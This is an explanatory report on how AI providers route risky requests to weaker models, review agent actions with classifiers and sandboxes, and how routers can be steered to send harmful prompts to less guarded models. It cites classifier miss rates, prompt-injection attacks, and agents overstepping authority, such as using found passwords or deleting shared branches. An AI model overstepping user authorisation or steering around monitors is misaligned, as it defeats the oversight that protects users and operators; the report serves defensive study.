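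Security workers complained about refusals before Fable existed. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a blog post from April, describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options for git, a common programming tool. Claude Code refused and told the user that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's policy. Under the later system, a weaker model would probably have answered, which would have spared the user most of the inconvenience without making the classifier more accurate.

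### What a missed request costs

If the classifier misses a dangerous request and Fable doesn't refuse it, the attacker gets abilities that the fallback was meant to withhold.

Before the June launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. The company doesn't expect to prevent every such attack, but it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

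Anthropic also tested Fable on a set of offensive hacking tasks and found that the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress. But Anthropic ran these tests in a mode that refused flagged requests, whereas Claude's apps pass them to Opus 4.8. An attacker using the apps would therefore get at least as much help as Opus 4.8 would give. Anthropic also did not try to evade the safeguards. The test shows that the classifiers recognise openly offensive tasks, but it does not measure how much harm remains possible when flagged requests go to Opus 4.8.

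### OpenAI: substitute, delay or block

OpenAI used fallback for cybersecurity some months before Fable. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, was the first the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that it might remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. OpenAI rerouted some traffic from this model to the older GPT-5.2. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that the safeguards might affect developers doing legitimate security work while OpenAI calibrated the classifiers.

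On 12 February a subscriber noticed that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had become slower and felt different. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, includes a log that lists GPT-5.2 as the model in the completed response. The user later wrote that the switching had returned even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI. OpenAI's system was flagging too many requests that month, which may explain this case, but the log doesn't show why GPT-5.2 answered.

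The benefit of this fallback is harder to see than that of Fable's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.2-Codex, the programming version of the older one. They did equally well on professional hacking challenges. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI judged that the older model wasn't consistent enough for the High rating, but it had no definite evidence that the newer one reached that level either. If the two models were almost equally dangerous, switching models on weak suspicion would have inconvenienced many developers to prevent little harm.

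OpenAI handled GPT-5.6 differently. Its guidance, written before the model reached ChatGPT, describes an additional automated check on some requests to the two stronger versions, Sol and Terra. The user waits during the check, then sees either the rest of the answer or a message that the content can't be shown. A user who doesn't want to wait can retry with Luna, a faster and less capable version that doesn't use this check, but Codex won't switch to Luna without telling the user.

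When the check clears a request that was flagged by mistake, the user waits longer but still gets the stronger model's answer. However, if an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily check every request it sends to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. The company also planned for activity in Codex to affect ChatGPT and vice versa. A security engineer could then wait longer for help with a holiday itinerary because of a day's legitimate work. New activity that looks risky extends the period, so the checks might rarely stop for people whose jobs regularly produce such requests.

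This rule does help against attackers who divide a project into innocent-looking pieces, which a dispatcher can miss when it judges requests one at a time. Once the earlier pieces have raised suspicion, the system checks everything from the account, including later pieces that look harmless by themselves.

For the API models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI blocks access instead of substituting another model. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a customer gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can limit the penalty to one person, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, the customer's entire organisation may lose access. OpenAI expects the safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic and acknowledges that they may flag legitimate research,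 but gives no error rate.

### When the other model is meant to be better

In September 2025 OpenAI began to route some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the person had chosen a different one. The mechanism resembles cybersecurity and biology fallback, which limits what a possibly malicious user can get, but its purpose is to give a vulnerable user a more careful answer from a model that spends longer on the request.

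If the dispatcher fails to flag a message from a user in distress, the model the user chose answers. Its reply may be no different from the one the reasoning model would have given, or the difference could matter a great deal to someone considering suicide.

The two systems also miss for different reasons. An attacker wants the classifier to miss and can keep rewording a request until it does. A person in distress usually isn't trying to evade the classifier, though they may hint at what is wrong or hide it. Ordinary conversations are therefore a better guide to how often a distress classifier misses than to how well a cybersecurity classifier would resist attack.

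Most flags would be false alarms, because crises are rare. If 150 of 100,000 conversations involved a crisis, and the dispatcher recognised 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, roughly seven in eight of the conversations it switched would involve no crisis. Most of those people would just get a slower reply. But someone who chose a model for its manner may be upset if the tone changes in the middle of a personal conversation, particularly if they take the change as a sign that the system has classified them as unwell.

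The two systems need different tests. For a capability fallback, a tester would measure how much the weaker model helps an attacker. For distress routing, they would need to compare both models' replies to the same conversations, preferably with clinicians as judges. Even a router that caught every distressed user would not help if the reasoning model's replies were no better.

### Verified users get a different route

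A classifier that reads only the text can't tell a defender from an attacker who uses the same words. Verified-access programmes also use the person's identity. Verification lowers *p*, the probability of malice in the earlier formula. If it reduced *p* from 1% to 0.1%, the request would drop from above the fallback threshold of 0.22% to below it.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos. A professional tester who asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit should get a reply from Opus 4.8. With approval, the tester could send the same request to Mythos 5.2, which is stronger than Opus 4.8, and get an answer from it.

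Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, which have applied since October 2026 to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, including Opus 5.5.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
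| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants for Defense Access must prove their identity and describe their work. Applicants for Red Team Access also need evidence of professional testing, such as certifications or a redacted report. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic warns that permitted work may still be blocked after a user is approved.

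Verified accounts become a target for theft, because a stolen one gives an attacker the less restricted route. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor login and makes organisations replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest level will require a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Participants must generally also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

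A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI has comparable arrangements called Trusted Access. Its basic level for cybersecurity in the API, Daybreak Blue, covers only a named person or service using a particular project, model and product. More specialised models require separate approval, called Daybreak Red. Outside these programmes, Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" as it refines its safeguards for Opus, so it may treat two unverified users differently.

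Identity is a better guide to intent than wording alone, but relying on it favours people who belong to an institution. An independent researcher can get Defense Access to Claude for confirming vulnerabilities, but can't apply for Red Team Access, which covers writing exploits, because it is open only to organisations.

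## Who decides which agent actions and accounts get reviewed?

Identity checks determine who may use a model for risky work. When the model is an agent, the operator also has to decide what it may do without asking. A programming agent can take hundreds of actions to fulfil one request. The program that runs it can let each action go ahead, send it to an automated reviewer, or wait for a person to decide. OpenAI says that in its own use of Codex, everyday low-risk actions should run without friction and higher-risk ones should stop for review. Anthropic and OpenAI differ considerably on which actions need review.

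### What reaches Claude Code's classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules determine which actions go to the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, any permission rule the user has written for an action applies first. If there isn't one, reads and edits in the working folder go ahead, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including attempts to start other agents.

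Edits to Claude Code's own settings or to a project's version history go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them. Otherwise, an agent could loosen its own permissions without review. In Code Mode, the classifier reviews Claude's code once before it runs, but not the individual tool calls inside it.

Ordinary edits skip the classifier because checking them would slow down routine work, and because version control lets the user inspect and undo them later. If an edit puts harmful code into a file and the agent then tries to run that file, the command goes to the classifier, which is instructed to judge what the code would do.

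The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It removes the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Without this information, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

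### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same text again and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
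| Test material | 10,000 real actions | 52 real actions | 1,000 synthetic attempts |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager if it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as using a password the agent happened to find. The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. Most of the classifier's 17% miss rate for overeager actions therefore comes from the slower, more careful second stage. Even if that stage were perfect, the classifier would still miss the 6.6% that the first stage lets through.

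With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The examples also leave out actions that nobody noticed, because they come from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with much worse results. Its 128 scenarios varied, among other things, how many objects an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Of the agent's 253 actions, 142 went beyond its authority, and auto mode missed 115 of those, or 81%. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%. Together, these figures imply that the classifier wrongly approved 64 actions and never received the other 51. Even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the unauthorised actions.

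The scenarios were probably much harder than ordinary work, since auto mode also blocked 19.8% of the harmless actions, but the split between the two kinds of miss is still informative. Anthropic's table gives the classifier's errors by stage but doesn't show how many dangerous actions the fixed rules let through.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fell from 12% to 7%.

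When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, anything the sandbox permits runs without review. For anything else, such as editing a file elsewhere on the computer, the agent must request approval, and a separate reviewer agent can decide in place of the user.

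*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. So 7.2% of actions were escalated to the automated reviewer, but only 0.03% to a person. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

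Codex decides which actions to review by where they can have an effect, while Claude Code relies more on what kind of action it is. Suppose an agent runs a command that deletes a user's uncommitted work inside the project folder. Codex would normally run it without review, because the sandbox allows changes there. Claude Code would send it to the classifier, along with a note of whether there is uncommitted work to lose. However, an unreviewed command in Codex can't affect anything outside the sandbox, even if it looks harmless but isn't.

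Users can undo this protection by writing broad permission rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. Such a command can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, while OpenAI's documentation advises users to write narrower ones.

The Codex reviewer also receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. It gets the agent's visible messages and command results, and it can look things up itself, though it rarely does. It could find out where job abc123 came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written.

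In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions, counting only attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That second figure drops to 90.2% with destructive deletions and data tampering included, although Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious. These rates measure the reviewer's decisions, so they don't cover harmful actions that the sandbox permits.

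Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode and Auto-review directly. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Most of this gap comes from the agents rather than their reviewers. Without review, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

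### When one agent gives work to another

A reviewer must have the user's request to judge whether an action is authorised. This judgement becomes difficult when a main agent, or orchestrator, divides a task among subagents.

In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Suppose the agent had instead told a subagent to delete the old branches on the server. In the subagent's session, the agent's instruction would appear in place of the user's message. A classifier that received only that session would treat the deletion as explicitly requested by the user.

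Claude Code therefore checks a subagent's work at three points:

| When | What the classifier reviews | If it flags something |
|---|---|---|
| Before the subagent starts | The delegated task, alongside the user's own messages | The subagent doesn't start |
| While it works | Each action that the fixed rules don't settle | The action doesn't run |
| When it finishes | Its work and its final report | The orchestrator gets the report with a warning |

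The check before the subagent starts is the best chance to notice that the orchestrator has asked for more than the user did. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.178 didn't have this check. The classifier now also reviews messages between agents, which could otherwise give the subagent new instructions after it has started.

The final check is for subagents that go wrong midway, perhaps after reading a web page with planted instructions. Any harmful action has already run by then, so a warning can only stop the orchestrator from relying on the result.

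A reviewer can lose access to the user's original request even with a single agent. If a user says "don't push", auto mode's classifier should block attempts to upload code, but it has to find that instruction in the conversation each time. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code condenses it, and the instruction may disappear. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction the user needs guaranteed.

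OpenAI's toolkit for building agents leaves more of this to the developer. *Guardrails and human review* explains that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. If a shop used one agent to greet the customer, another to issue refunds and a third to write the reply, the refund agent would get neither check, even though it is the one that moves money.

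OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that can do the damage, in this case the refund tool, so that it runs no matter which agent calls the tool. A check that receives only "refund £400" can test whether the amount is too high, but it can't test whether the customer asked for a refund unless the developer also passes it enough of the original conversation.

### When no reviewer is available

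For agents that take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable, and to make ambiguous or high-risk actions wait for a person. Developers have to build this review process themselves, because applications that use OpenAI's API don't inherit Codex's Auto-review.

The toolkit lets an agent wait for a person's decision without losing its work. When an action needs approval, the program can save the agent's state and resume the same run hours later, once someone has decided. The delay may still matter.

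Claude Code fails closed for individual actions. According to Anthropic's error reference, an action doesn't run if the classifier is unavailable or returns an unreadable answer. Claude can try again and can continue with read-only work in the meantime. If a conversation is too long for the classifier to read and Claude Code can't shorten it, an interactive session asks the user instead.

If the classifier is unavailable for a subagent's final review, the orchestrator still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This exception is reasonable because the subagent's riskier actions have already been reviewed, but it relies on the orchestrator following the note.

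### Reviewing accounts

Companies also review people's conduct over time. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran account enforcement alongside its two-tier content monitor, scanning conversations for signs that someone was trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, then decided whether to ban the account. OpenAI also looked for banned users returning under other accounts, and said it might notify the police in extreme cases.

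Account review may come too late to stop a particular answer, but it can catch someone who needs many answers. OpenAI expected that an attacker would have to probe the model for weeks or months to cause severe harm. If each dangerous conversation independently had a 10% chance of raising a flag, someone who had 20 such conversations would have an 88% chance of raising at least one.

OpenAI tested the process by sending two days of traffic from its red-teamers through it. Every red-teamer active in that period reached the queue for high-risk human review, and staff then reviewed and banned the accounts.

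The test shows that the whole process worked, from automated flag to human decision. But the dispatcher had an easy job because these users repeatedly tried to get dangerous material. A patient attacker who asked one careful question a week would be much harder to find. OpenAI didn't report how many accounts were in the test, how long the bans took, or how many ordinary users entered the queue over the same period. The last figure matters most for running the queue day to day, since ordinary users vastly outnumber attackers.

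In August 2025 OpenAI described a similar arrangement for ChatGPT conversations about harming other people, which it sends to a small team of reviewers. The team can read only a tiny share of all ChatGPT conversations, so the automated step has to be very selective.

### How reviewers' time sets the threshold

Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, 50 of which involve a real threat. Its five reviewers can each read 40 conversations a day, or 200 in total. The table shows what happens at three thresholds if the reviewers take cases in the order they arrive (all the numbers are invented).

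| Escalation rate | New cases per day | Real threats among them | Backlog after 30 days | Real threats reviewed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 25 | None | 25 |
| 0.03% | 300 | 35 | 3,000 | 23 |
| 0.10% | 1,000 | 45 | 24,000 | 9 |

Lowering the threshold puts more real threats in the queue, but the reviewers get to fewer of them. At an escalation rate of 0.10%, a case that arrives on day 30 has 120 days of work ahead of it, so reviewers would read a warning about an attack the following week too late for it to be useful.

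Reviewing the highest scores first would help. The team would read the 200 most suspicious conversations each day and find between 25 and 35 real threats. But it would rarely review the rest, so the effective threshold would be the score of the 200th conversation, whatever threshold the operator had set. Lowering the effective threshold would take more reviewers, faster reviews or another automated check before the queue.

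DoorDash, a food delivery company, automates the review of its chat messages. Customers and couriers exchange more than 4 million messages each day. Pereira explains in *SafeChat* that a small classifier clears most of them and sends under 10% to a language model. Even 1% of all messages would be 40,000 a day, and each decision has to be made within a fraction of a second. People still label past examples to test the system, but DoorDash stops at about a thousand because when it tried more, according to Pereira, people "would just answer with anything".

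Reviewers also miss more as they review more cases. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code, and replaced one ordinary permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

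These testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than someone whose own database was at risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss. When the second stage of a cascade is a person, that stage's recall falls as the escalation rate rises, so a dispatcher that escalates more can end up catching less, even without a backlog.

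Too many alerts can also lead people to turn a check off. When OpenAI built an automated code reviewer, it accepted slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because users bypass a noisy system. Anthropic's data are consistent with this, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all permission prompts.

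## How do harmful requests end up on the less protected route?

A harmful request can reach a poorly protected model without anyone trying to send it there. The clearest evidence comes from cost-saving routers, which send hard questions to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheap model. The cheap model may also be less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Harmful prompts and a cost-saving router

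In a study first released in April 2025, Kassem and colleagues had a router built by Ong and colleagues choose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model. They gave it 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection, in three forms: plain, with an automatically optimised jailbreak, and rewritten to be persuasive. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Form of the prompt | Sent to Mistral-7B | Success against Mistral-7B | Success against GPT-4o | Implied success against the routed system |
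|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Optimised jailbreak | 84% | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Persuasion | 94% | 100% | 60% | 98% |

The last column combines the others, assuming each model's success rate applies equally to the prompts it received. GPT-4o alone would have refused every plain prompt, but with the router in front of it, nearly all of them got a harmful answer. The sample is small, and the paper also gives the first figure as 96%, a difference of one prompt.

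Both models are old, so these rates are not current. A newer small model would probably refuse at least some of the plain prompts. But the same failure can happen whenever a router chooses between models that differ in how well they refuse harmful requests, using a score that doesn't reflect that difference.

Other routers gave very different results. One based on BERT, a small text model, sent 8% of the harmful prompts to the stronger model, and one based on Llama 3 8B sent 48%. Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models. The one for Anthropic's models sent 10% to the stronger model, and the one for Meta's sent 69%. The paper doesn't report how often those companies' smaller models gave harmful answers, so Claude 3 Haiku may have refused most of the 90% it received.

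### Why harmful requests looked easy

A request for a tutorial on mail fraud is short, needs no calculation and reads like an ordinary writing task. A small model can write fluent text on the subject, and the router's objective had no term for harm, so there was little reason to send the request to a larger, more expensive model.

Simplicity is only part of the explanation. The same router sent all 1,000 simple arithmetic word problems in one set to GPT-4o, although the weaker model could have answered them just as well. It seems to have routed by type of task, sending mathematics and code to the strong model and most writing to the weak one. Requests for harmful instructions probably went to the weak model because they resembled writing tasks.

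The training data may also have taught the router to avoid models that refuse. About 80,000 of its roughly 200,000 training examples were people's votes on Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4 judged the rest. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, describes a study by Pasch of about 50,000 such votes, in which refusals on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. If GPT-4o refuses a harmful request and a weaker model complies, the voter will probably prefer the weaker model. Training the router to predict such votes would then reward it for sending harmful requests to the weaker model. Nobody has tested this explanation on these routers, and GPT-4 may have rated refusals higher than people did. Pasch's comparison also did not adjust for differences between the prompts that models refuse and those they answer.

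Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 harmful prompts sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the training data. They suggest this might indicate a backdoor, meaning that someone planted examples to produce the behaviour. Ordinary voting could produce the same pattern, so the finding is weak evidence of a backdoor.

An operator's choice of threshold can make the problem worse. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the median scores that four routers gave to different kinds of question. For the type of router that Kassem and colleagues mainly used, the median was 0.26 for school mathematics, 0.16 for open-ended questions and 0.10 for harmful prompts. If an operator set the threshold at 0.16, half of the open-ended questions would go to the strong model, but well over half of the harmful prompts would probably go to the weak one. The BERT router also gave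 harmful prompts the lowest median, but the other two routers did not.

*MultiTurnRoute* (2026) notes that existing routers, which companies have widely adopted, treat each query in a conversation in isolation. A message such as "now give me the exact amounts" looks trivial by itself, even if the earlier messages make its purpose plain.

### Adding safety to the objective

The strongest model may not be the safest, so sending it every suspicious request would not reliably solve this. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 open models on usefulness and on security, meaning resistance to harmful requests and malicious instructions. The most secure model ranked ninth in usefulness, and the fourth most useful ranked ninth in security.

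Their router, SCRouter, therefore predicts the two qualities separately and combines them:

*Q* = (1 − *w*) × usefulness + *w* × security

Here *w* is a probe's estimate of the probability that the query is security-sensitive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 0.90 for usefulness and 0.40 for security, and model B scores 0.70 and 0.95. A has the higher combined score when *w* is 0.05 (0.88 to 0.71), and B does when *w* is 0.90 (0.93 to 0.45). SCRouter then weighs this score against cost and also chooses how long the reply may be.

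On a scale where random selection scores 0 and an ideal router scores 100, SCRouter scored 72 on security queries from familiar sources, and the best older router scored 39. On unfamiliar sources, SCRouter fell to 47, and most older routers fell to about zero or below, no better than choosing at random.

Much of SCRouter's own fall came from its probe, which recognised 99.6% of security queries from familiar sources but only 74.2% from unfamiliar ones. SCRouter therefore treated about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones as ordinary questions. The safety term works only when another small classifier detects that it should apply. The 74.2% isn't quite a recall for harmful requests, because the security category also includes tests of privacy, bias and moral judgment.

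Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, question how much routing for safety achieves. They used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests, and tested routers on categories of harm that were absent from the training data. With two models to choose from, always using the one that had been safer on the training categories gave harmful answers 23.0% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a trained router. In 91% of these comparisons, the router sent every test request to that same safer model. Routing did better when the test requests came from familiar categories. An operator could therefore get most of the benefit against new kinds of harm by choosing one model carefully, though this might mean refusing more harmless requests. The safest of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

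### Steering a request on purpose

People can also exploit a router deliberately, by adding text that changes its choice. Zhang, Xu and colleagues distinguish three aims.

| Attacker's aim | Request affected | Where it goes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise costs | Another user's easy question | Stronger model | The operator pays more |
| Lower quality | Another user's hard question | Weaker model | The user gets a worse answer |
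| Get past safeguards | The attacker's own harmful request | Less guarded model | The attacker gets a harmful answer |

In the first two, the attacker has to intercept and alter someone else's requests, but in the third the attacker is the user and needs no such access.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the third aim with 250 harmful prompts, most of which already contained a jailbreak. They set each router's threshold so that, before any steering, about half of the prompts went to each model. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and Mixtral, the weaker model, to 76%. The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer.

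| Router | No steering | Attacker can see the router's scores | Attacker has no access to the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Matrix factorisation (the type in Kassem's main test) | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similarity to past questions | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

Even in the first column, none of the routers did much better than chance at keeping harmful prompts away from Mixtral. Sending half of the prompts to each model at random would have produced harmful answers 43.2% of the time.

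Steering made a large difference to the matrix factorisation router and much less to most of the others. Across the nine combinations of router and attack, it moved an average of 33% of the prompts that would otherwise have gone to GPT-4o to the weaker model. The paper's conclusion reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but that figure doesn't describe attempts to steer requests to the weaker model. Those attempts seem to be harder because added text tends to make a request look more complex, which can send it to the stronger model instead.

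The threshold also limits what we can learn from these results about unintended misrouting. An operator wouldn't normally choose a threshold that sends half of all harmful prompts to the stronger model. In Kassem and colleagues' main test, nearly all the plain prompts already went to the weaker model, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing by steering them there.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 Adversa AI report that users could steer GPT-5's router to get harmful answers from a less secure model. Their own experiments cover only the four open routers.

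### Control plane integrity

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) call the general problem one of control plane integrity. The control plane, a term from computer networking, is the part of a system that decides which models to run. It has integrity if users can't subvert its decisions with the text they submit.

The operator states a policy about which requests may go to which models. In one example from the paper, at most a fraction ε of requests may go to the expensive model. An attack succeeds if it produces a set of requests that breaks the policy, even if all the answers are harmless and correct. For instance, a user might steer their own questions to the expensive model to get better answers than they have paid for.

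In their experiments, adding a short piece of text to a query usually sent it to the expensive model, on both open and commercial routers. They did not test whether steering queries this way helps harmful requests escape detection, though they suggest it could. The red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ doesn't settle this for screening stages either, because its results cover the whole cascade.

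The definition is useful partly because it shows that a cost policy doesn't cover where harmful requests go. The router that sent 98% of plain harmful prompts to Mistral-7B would have satisfied any limit on the use of GPT-4o. To count that as a failure, the operator would need a separate policy, such as a ban on sending harmful requests to a model without a monitor. Checking such a policy is harder than counting calls to GPT-4o, because someone has to decide which requests were harmful.

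### Training a router to resist small changes

Research on "learning to defer" studies a broader version of the problem, in which a trained rule assigns each input to a model or to one of several experts, who may be human. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who slightly alters the input so that it goes to the wrong expert. The motive might be money, since an accomplice could steer more cases to a specialist who is paid per case.

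Their method trains the rule against the worst change of a limited size. Minimising the worst-case loss directly would take too much computation, so they minimise a smoother substitute and prove that success on the substitute carries over. In simplified form, the guarantee is

*excess worst-case loss* ≤ ε₀ + *c* × ε₁

where ε₀ is how far the main model falls short of the best possible, ε₁ is how far the rule falls short on the substitute loss, and *c* is a constant, about 0.69 for one common choice of loss. The simple form assumes that the rule is flexible enough to represent the best possible choices. As training improves, the rule's average performance under attack approaches the best that any rule could achieve. But the guarantee doesn't certify the route of any particular input, and the best achievable performance may still be poor.

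The experiments used photographs and house prices. The table gives accuracy at classifying small photographs.

| | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that sends inputs to any wrong expert | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that sends inputs to the weakest expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

In the last row, the closest parallel to steering a request to the least guarded model, robust training prevented nearly all of the damage. But it lowered accuracy by almost six points when nobody was attacking. The drop was only half a point in a test of object detection, and there was none for predicting house prices.

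These results don't transfer easily to chatbots. Montreuil and colleagues limit the attacker to small numerical changes, but someone writing to a chatbot can reword the whole request. They also assume that the change affects which expert gets the input but not how that expert answers. A language model usually receives the same altered text as its router, so the change could affect the answer as well as the routing.

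### Detecting steered requests

RerouteGuard, which is unrelated to RouteGuard, tries to catch steered requests before they reach the router. It compares each request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if more than two comparisons indicate a steering attempt. The check takes about 0.009 seconds.

In tests with three kinds of attack and four sets of questions, RerouteGuard classified 99% to 100% of requests correctly. The paper reports an average false positive rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. RerouteGuard wrongly flagged about 4% of a separate set of difficult but honest questions. Even at a rate of 2.5%, it would block about 250 of every 10,000 ordinary requests.

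Simpler defences did worse. A filter for unnatural text missed every attack written in readable language. Taking a majority vote among four routers stopped almost no attacks, because the same additions worked on all four.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Those who could see only its scores never succeeded, while those with full access to its internals succeeded 26–32% of the time. Few outsiders would have that access to a commercial service, but anyone would if the operator used a publicly released version.

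All of these defence tests used harmless questions that an attacker was steering to the expensive model, so they didn't measure whether RerouteGuard catches harmful prompts being steered to a weaker one. Its detection rate could be much lower for those prompts, because the text added to steer them is different and the defence was trained on simple, harmless questions. RerouteGuard also can't help with the misrouting that Kassem and colleagues found, since a plain harmful prompt contains no steering text to detect.

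Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose requests go to the strong model unusually often. Looking for users whose requests go to the cheap model unusually often would give a weaker signal in a system that sends most traffic to that model. If 80% of ordinary requests go to the cheap model, about 1% of ordinary users who send 20 requests will have all 20 go there by chance. With a million such users, that is over 11,000 people to investigate.

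### The same minimum on every route

An operator can also make a wrong route less dangerous. If an attacker can force every request onto one route, the router gives no protection, and the rate of harmful answers is that of the model on that route. The table applies this to the figures for GPT-4o and Mixtral, assuming a monitor catches 80% of each model's harmful answers.

| Where the monitor runs | Harmful answers if half of the prompts go to each model | Harmful answers if all go to Mixtral |
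|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 43.2% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o's route only | 39.0% | 76.0% |
| Mixtral's route only | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Both routes | 8.6% | 15.2% |

An operator who can afford only one monitor should put it on the weaker model's route, even though that route usually carries most of the traffic and the monitor could cost more than the model. Monitoring only the stronger, more expensive model's route leaves the attacker's best option unmonitored.

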